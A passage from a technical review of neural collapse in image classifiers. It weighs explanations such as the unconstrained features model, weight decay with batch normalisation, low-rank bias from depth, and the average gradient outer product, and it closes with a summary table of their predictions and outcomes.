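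An engineer can therefore build layers that mostly separate classes or mostly compress them, but there is little evidence that layers in ordinary networks specialize this way. In most of these networks, a ratio combining separation and compression improves with depth, at a pace that depends on the data and the training method. Distinct rates for separation and compression have been proved only for linear networks, and even there only the compression rate is firmly established.

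## Other explanations: regularisation, normalisation, low rank and depth

If the layers of ordinary networks don't divide the work of reducing within-class spread and separating the classes, low spread and wide separation may have a common cause. The two-job account suggests that each has its own cause, so a change in training could alter one without affecting the other. Other proposed explanations include penalties on large weights, batch normalisation, and a preference for features that use few directions. Some of these predict that spread falls as separation grows, while others predict that spread disappears but the classes are no longer evenly spaced.

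### The minimum of a penalised loss

In *Neural collapse with unconstrained features*, Mixon, Parshall and Pi (2020) replaced the feature extractor with freely trainable feature vectors, one for each training image. A linear classifier acts on these vectors. The justification for this "unconstrained features model" is that modern networks have enough parameters to give their training images almost any features.

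Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features*, studied this model with cross-entropy and weight decay. They minimise

Ave(cross-entropy) + (λ_W/2)‖W‖² + (λ_H/2)‖H‖² + (λ_b/2)‖b‖²,

where W holds the class vectors, H the features and b the biases. With equally large classes and at least as many feature dimensions as classes, they prove that every global minimum is fully collapsed. A short argument shows why.

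If the classifier is fixed, each feature affects only its own image's loss and its own penalty. Cross-entropy is convex in the feature and the squared-length penalty is strictly convex, so their sum has a single minimum, which depends only on the image's class. All images of a class therefore end up with the same feature. Without the penalty, those features could still differ in directions that the classifier ignores.

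The spacing follows from the limit that the penalty puts on the scores. Let h_c be the shared feature of class c, and let m be the average gap between a correct score and a wrong one. Convexity gives

average loss ≥ log(1 + (C − 1)exp(−m)),

m = (1/(C − 1)) Σ_c (w_c − w̄)·(h_c − h̄) ≤ ‖W‖‖H‖/(C − 1),

where w̄ and h̄ are averages over the classes and H now has one column per class. For a given penalty, m is largest when the class vectors and the features each sum to zero and every h_c is proportional to w_c. The loss reaches its lower bound only if all the gaps are equal. Together, these conditions force equal lengths and equal angles, which is the simplex arrangement. (If the penalty is too strong, the minimum is at zero and there are no classes to arrange.)

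The same loss produces both properties, but for different reasons. Low spread requires only the penalty on the features and holds for any fixed classifier. Even spacing also depends on how the classifier and the features share the penalty, so a change to the model could remove even spacing while preserving low spread.

Zhu and colleagues also prove that training can't get stuck at a poor local minimum if there are more feature dimensions than classes. Every point where the gradient is zero is either a global minimum or a saddle, where the loss decreases in some direction. *On the Optimization Landscape of Neural Collapse under MSE Loss* (2022) proves the same for squared error.

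Mixon and colleagues used squared error without any penalty and started training from very small values. The gradient of their loss shows how spread changes. If δ is the deviation of a feature from its class mean, then

dδ/dt = −WᵀWδ.

While W is small, δ hardly changes but the class means grow exponentially, so the relative spread falls at first because the classes move apart. Once W has grown, δ shrinks under the same equation, but only in directions that the classifier uses. A single training rule therefore produces separation first and then compression, as with the S-shaped curve described earlier.

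### Tests of the unconstrained model

The model contains no images, so it predicts collapse even when the labels are unrelated to the images. Zhu and colleagues gave every CIFAR-10 training image a random label and trained four-layer fully connected networks and 18-layer residual networks of various widths. Wider networks collapsed further and made fewer training errors. Images with the same random label have nothing systematic in common, so a network can reduce the spread within a class without finding any shared content.

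The model also predicts that the choice of optimiser shouldn't affect collapse. An 18-layer residual network collapsed on MNIST and CIFAR-10 when trained with stochastic gradient descent, with Adam, and with LBFGS, which estimates the curvature of the loss. But test accuracy differed noticeably between the optimisers, so collapse on the training images does not determine how well a network classifies new ones. Mixon and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't address this, because it defines features only for the training images.

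Ordinary weight decay penalises the weights of every layer, whereas the model penalises the features directly. When Zhu and colleagues trained networks with the model's penalty, test accuracy was 99.57% on MNIST and 77.92% on CIFAR-10, against 99.60% and 78.42% with ordinary weight decay. Both penalties led to similar collapse, so penalising the features directly seems to be a harmless simplification.

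A more serious limitation is that the model ignores the data, including which classes look alike. It predicts complete collapse however hard the task is, but ordinary ImageNet networks, as described earlier, keep about 65% of their feature variance within classes. The model describes where training would lead if the network could produce any features whatever the input, and real networks may stop far short of that point.

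### Weight decay and batch normalisation

Pan and Cao (2023), in *Towards Understanding Neural Collapse*, ask how far a network must have collapsed if its loss is near, but not at, the minimum. After subtracting the global mean from the features, they measure the average cosine between features of the same class and the average cosine between features of two different classes. At full collapse with C classes, these averages are 1 and −1/(C − 1), respectively.

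Their theorem covers networks with batch normalisation just before the classifier. In their version, normalisation gives coordinate k of the feature a mean of zero and a variance of γ_k², where γ_k is learned. The mean squared length of the features is therefore Σ_k γ_k², and weight decay on the γ_k limits it. Batch normalisation thus turns a penalty on weights into a penalty on feature length, and the latter penalty was an assumption in the unconstrained model.

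Suppose the penalised cross-entropy is within ε of its minimum and λ is the strength of weight decay. For at least a share 1 − δ of the classes, Pan and Cao prove that

within-class cosine ≥ 1 − ((C − 1)/C)·√(128ρε(1 − δ)/δ), with ρ = (C·e/λ)^(κC),

where e is about 2.718 and κ is a small constant. Stronger weight decay lowers ρ, so the same ε guarantees tighter classes. The guarantee for the angles between classes also improves, but more slowly. If ε falls by a factor of a million, the allowed error shrinks about a thousandfold for the within-class cosine and only about tenfold for the between-class cosine.

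The bound is too loose to predict how much a real network collapses. With ten classes, λ = 0.0005 and κ = 0.1 (a value chosen for illustration), ρ is about 54,000. The bound then guarantees a within-class cosine of 0.9 for 90% of the classes only if the loss is within about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ of its minimum.

The experiments are more useful. Pan and Cao generated artificial data, labelled it with a random three-layer network, and trained four-layer and six-layer networks on it, five times per setting. They recorded the lowest within-class cosine of any class and the highest between-class cosine of any pair of classes. Collapse was stronger with batch normalisation than without it, and in the networks with batch normalisation, both cosines moved closer to their collapsed values as weight decay increased. They add that stronger weight decay helps only up to a limit.

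These results favour a shared cause, because tightness and spacing improved together. But collapse does not always require either technique. Min and colleagues proved collapse for two-layer networks without weight decay or normalisation. Weight decay and batch normalisation seem to influence how far a network collapses, rather than whether it can collapse.

### A preference for low rank

The rank of a set of vectors is the number of independent directions they span. A simplex of C classes spans C − 1 directions, the most that centred class means can span. *Neural Collapse versus Low-rank Bias* (Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli, 2024) shows that weight decay in deep models can favour far fewer directions.

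The extended unconstrained model adds L weight matrices after the free features, with a ReLU between neighbouring matrices. The loss is squared error with a penalty on the features and on every matrix. Because the model has no biases, the class means are perpendicular and equal in length under full collapse. Subtracting their average from each one gives a simplex.

To see where the preference comes from, ignore all the ReLUs but the last. The features just before it are then a product of L matrices. If this product has singular values s_i, which measure its size along independent directions, the smallest possible penalty on the factors is proportional to

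Σ_i s_i^(2/L).

A matrix with ten singular values of 1 and a matrix with five of √2 both have a sum of squares of 10, so with L = 1 their penalties are equal. With L = 2 the penalties are 10 and 7.1, and with L = 4 they are 10 and 5.9. As L grows, the penalty approaches the number of nonzero singular values, which is the rank.

A classifier for C classes still needs scores of nearly full rank, and the last ReLU can supply the missing directions. Súkeník and colleagues constructed solutions that use this. For example, a network can represent six classes in four dimensions and then separate them fully. Each class activates a different pair of four units, so the class with pair (1, 2) has the feature (1, 1, 0, 0) and the class with pair (1, 3) has (1, 0, 1, 0). The next layer has six units, each of which adds a different pair of the four values and subtracts the other two. For the class with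 pair (1, 2), one unit gives 2, one gives −2 and the other four give 0. The ReLU sets the negative value to 0, which leaves a different single unit active for each class.

In the middle layers of this network, two class means are 60° apart if their pairs share a unit and 90° apart otherwise. Measured from their centre, the six means form three pairs of opposite vectors, and each pair is perpendicular to the other two. The cosine between any two means is therefore 0 or −1, whereas in a simplex of six classes it would always be −0.2.

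Súkeník and colleagues prove that constructions of this kind have a lower loss than full collapse if L is at least 4 and there are six or more classes, or if L is 3 and there are ten or more. Each layer must also have at least as many units as there are classes. For ten classes, the middle layers need rank 5 instead of 10. With only two classes or two weight matrices, full collapse is still optimal.

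At every optimum of the deep model, all images of a class still have the same feature in the last layer, so there is no within-class spread. Scatter within classes would tend to raise the rank of the features, so a preference for low rank favours tight classes, but it works against even spacing between them. This is better evidence that tight classes can occur without even spacing than most of the experiments with separate loss terms, because here a single objective preserves the first property and disrupts the second. It also counts against the idea that training always favours the widest possible separation.

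### Low rank in trained networks

When Súkeník and colleagues trained the model itself with ten classes and L = 4, the middle layers had ranks between 5 and 8, and the loss was lower than it would be under full collapse. They then attached four fully connected layers to a 20-layer residual network and trained it on CIFAR-10, penalising only the residual network's output and the added layers. The ranks were 5 or 6, and within-class spread still collapsed.

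With ordinary weight decay on all weights, the third of five added layers had a rank of 8 or 9 on CIFAR-10 and between 5 and 7 on MNIST. But this required weight decay of 0.08 and 0.04, about a hundred times the common setting of 0.0005. With weaker weight decay or wider layers, training often ended in full collapse, even though full collapse had a higher loss than the low-rank solutions. Because full collapse isn't the best solution in deep models, the researchers conclude that it comes from the way gradient descent searches.

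Garrod and Keating (2024), in *The Persistence of Neural Collapse Despite Low-Rank Bias*, extend the result to cross-entropy. They prove that the number of significant singular values at the global minimum stays below a fixed limit as depth increases. They also find that fully collapsed solutions are more common in the loss landscape than other solutions that training could settle on, and argue that this is why collapse appears so often in experiments.

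### Depth without a penalty

Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Depth*, found that depth alone, without weight decay, leads to similarly uneven spacing. Their model has free features followed by L weight matrices, with no ReLUs, and they train it using cross-entropy with no penalty.

Without a penalty, the weights grow forever and the loss approaches zero for many arrangements. Once the loss is low enough, training moves towards solutions that, for every image, keep a margin of at least 1 between the correct score and the highest wrong one, using the smallest total squared weights. These solutions can be local optima, so training may not reach the best one.

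The score matrix is the product of L weight matrices and the feature matrix. If each of these L + 1 matrices has Frobenius norm 1, spread equally over r directions, the product has norm r^(−L/2). For ten classes and L = 4, this is 0.25 with two directions and 0.012 with the nine directions that a simplex requires. Using fewer directions makes the scores larger but reduces the angles between classes.

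The table compares three arrangements of ten classes whose features have already collapsed. It lists each arrangement's margin, multiplied by 1,000, when every matrix has a total squared size of 1.

| Weight matrices (L) | Simplex, 9 directions | Five pairs of opposites, 5 directions | Regular decagon, 2 directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 111 | 100 | 19 |
| 2 | 37 | 45 | 14 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 4.0 | 4.8 |

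The smallest angle between two classes is 96.4° in the simplex, 90° in the pairs of opposites and 36° in the decagon. With one weight matrix, the simplex has the largest margin of the three. With two, the pairs of opposites have a larger margin than the simplex, and with five, the decagon has the largest despite its narrow angles. Garrod and colleagues describe this as trading discrimination for confidence, because larger scores lower the loss without making the classes easier to tell apart by angle.

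They prove that the simplex is no longer the best solution for six or more classes with L = 2, or for four or more classes with L ≥ 3, although it remains a local optimum. As L approaches infinity, the best arrangement is a regular polygon with one corner per class. That theorem assumes that the features of each class have already collapsed, that all features have equal length, and that the score matrix has no negative eigenvalues.

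The polygon is also the best arrangement for a shallow network with only two feature dimensions, so depth acts like a narrow layer even when every layer is wide. Jiang and colleagues call the best arrangements for a limited number of dimensions softmax codes. For other ranks, experiments showed that deep models ending at rank r had almost the same margins as shallow models with r feature dimensions, but Garrod and colleagues have not proved that the arrangements are the same.

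Depth also affects the early stages of training. For a special starting point that keeps the singular vectors fixed, each singular value a of the score matrix grows roughly as

da/dt = a^(2L/(L+1))

while the scores are small. With L = 3 the exponent is 1.5, so larger values grow faster in relative terms. If two values start at 0.02 and 0.01, the smaller one has reached only about 0.027 when the larger one reaches 0.1. Their ratio has grown from 2 to 3.7, and the scores are on their way to low rank.

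Width has the opposite effect. In a very wide model with small random starting weights, the first change in the scores points almost exactly towards the simplex, with nearly equal singular values. Because the values are so close, the tendency of larger ones to grow faster has little effect. This may explain why ordinary wide networks collapse so often, even if other arrangements would have a larger margin.

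### The test on image classifiers

Garrod and colleagues trained 20-layer residual networks with added fully connected layers on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The effective rank of the average scores fell as they added layers and generally rose as they widened them. At the shallowest setting, L = 1, the rank was close to nine, as in a simplex. The effect of depth was stronger on MNIST than on CIFAR-10.

Across 45 MNIST networks, lower rank usually went with lower test accuracy. This is weak evidence that low-rank arrangements generalise worse, because the networks also differed in depth and width, which could affect accuracy other than through rank. An untrained network can also have high rank and classify badly.

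The added layers in these tests had no shortcut connections, but most of the networks in Papyan and colleagues' original experiments did. VGG, the one family without them, showed the weakest collapse. Garrod and colleagues suggest that shortcut connections help the simplex to form. If they are right, counting layers will overstate the effect of depth in many common networks.

### The average gradient outer product

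The explanations so far hardly depend on what the images contain. Beaglehole and colleagues propose one that does, based on how a predictor's output changes when its input changes. Let J(x) be the matrix of derivatives of all C outputs with respect to the input x. The average gradient outer product is

M = (1/N) Σ_i J(x_i) J(x_i)ᵀ,

where the sum runs over the N training images. If the outputs do not change along some direction at any training image, M is zero in that direction. Multiplying the data by M, or by its square root, therefore removes variation to which the predictor is insensitive and enlarges variation to which it is sensitive.

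To see how this compresses classes, suppose a linear predictor f(x) = βᵀx fits the labels exactly, so that βᵀx = e_c for every image x of class c. Then M = ββᵀ, and Mx = βe_c is the same for every image of the class, so multiplying by M once removes all the within-class spread.

In the layered network described earlier, which they built without backpropagation, each layer's learned linear map is the square root of M. They compute M from a kernel predictor (one based on similarities between images) fitted to that layer's input. After 18 layers on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, centred features had cosines close to 1 within a class and close to −1/9 between classes. The layers learn only M, so the experiment shows that M can produce both properties.

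Beaglehole and colleagues also prove that the data's distance from full collapse shrinks by at least a constant factor per layer, up to a small error. The proof requires at least as many input dimensions as images and a predictor that is close to linear. In another theorem, they consider a kernel method that fits the labels with a penalty on complexity, and they optimise the similarities between training images as part of the same problem. The unique optimum is a similarity of 1 within classes and 0 between them, so again a single objective produces tight classes and even spacing.

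For ordinary networks, the argument relies on a correlation. In networks that started from small weights, the weight matrices did most of the compression, as described earlier. Beaglehole and colleagues compared each layer's WᵀW with the M of the rest of the network. At the end of training, the cosine between the two averaged 0.74, both for a residual network on CIFAR-10 and for a fully connected network on MNIST. By their estimate, chance would give at most about 0.04.

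The strong resemblance between WᵀW and M doesn't prove that M causes the compression in ordinary training. They may match because both reflect the directions that help predict the labels. Testing the causal claim would require changing M during training without changing how well the network fits its labels.

In ordinary networks, within-class spread fell through the layers, but the class means became clearly more evenly spaced only in the last layer. Beaglehole and colleagues attribute this to the preference for low rank, which is strong when training starts from small weights. The gradient explanation is therefore more convincing for the fall in spread than for the even spacing.

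### Grokking and the information bottleneck

*Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence* instead uses within-class variance to explain grokking and information bottleneck behaviour. Grokking is a sudden improvement on new data long after a network has fitted its training data. According to the information bottleneck theory, a good network keeps only the information in its input that helps predict the label. Some researchers have observed networks doing this in two phases, first fitting the labels and later discarding information.

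For grokking, the paper bounds the test error. Let V be the variance of new images around the mean of their class, and let d be the distance from that mean to the boundary with another class. If the mean lies on the correct side, the probability of an error across this boundary is at most

1/(1 + d²/V).

With d = 1, the bound is 50% when V = 1 and about 1% when V = 0.01. It depends only on the ratio of d² to V, so moving the class mean ten times further from the boundary would lower the bound as much as cutting the variance a hundredfold. The formula is therefore no reason to credit compression rather than separation.

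The information bottleneck bound depends on the spread within classes but not on the distance between them. The paper scales the features so that the longest has length 1 and adds Gaussian noise with variance σ², since otherwise the information in a continuous feature could be infinite. A feature then carries at most V/(2σ²) of information about the image beyond the image's label. The bound also depends on the chosen noise, though, and halving σ makes it four times larger.

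In the MNIST experiment described earlier, stronger weight decay made variance and estimated surplus information fall sooner and test accuracy rise sooner. The information estimates are rough because the researchers first compressed the data to four dimensions, and some were negative, which is impossible for the true quantity. A different measure of dependence showed the same pattern.

Because spacing and variance improved almost together, we can't tell from the experiment which of them raised test accuracy. The experiment does support the idea that weight decay influences when the features collapse, and that this collapse, including the low within-class spread, then affects how well the network classifies new images.

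### Predictions and outcomes

The table marks an explanation as a competitor if it contradicts part of the two-job description, and as a cause if it could explain why the two properties appear.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Outcome | Relation to the two-job description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum of a penalised loss | Collapse with random labels and with any optimiser | Found in small image classifiers; much less complete on ImageNet | Cause of both properties; competes with the idea of two objectives |
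| Weight decay and batch normalisation | Tighter classes and more even spacing together | Found on artificial data; the theorem is too loose to say how much | Cause of the extent of collapse |
| Preference for low rank | Low spread with uneven spacing in deep networks | Found, but ordinary training needed very strong weight decay | Cause of low spread; competes over even spacing |
| Depth without a penalty | Fewer directions as layers are added | Found; greater width works against it | Competes over even spacing |
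| Average gradient outer product | Compression by learned linear maps | Found; even spacing appeared only in the last layer of ordinary networks | Cause of low spread |
| Variance as the cause of grokking | Better test accuracy when spread falls | Found, but spacing improved at the same time | Neither; it explains effects of low spread |
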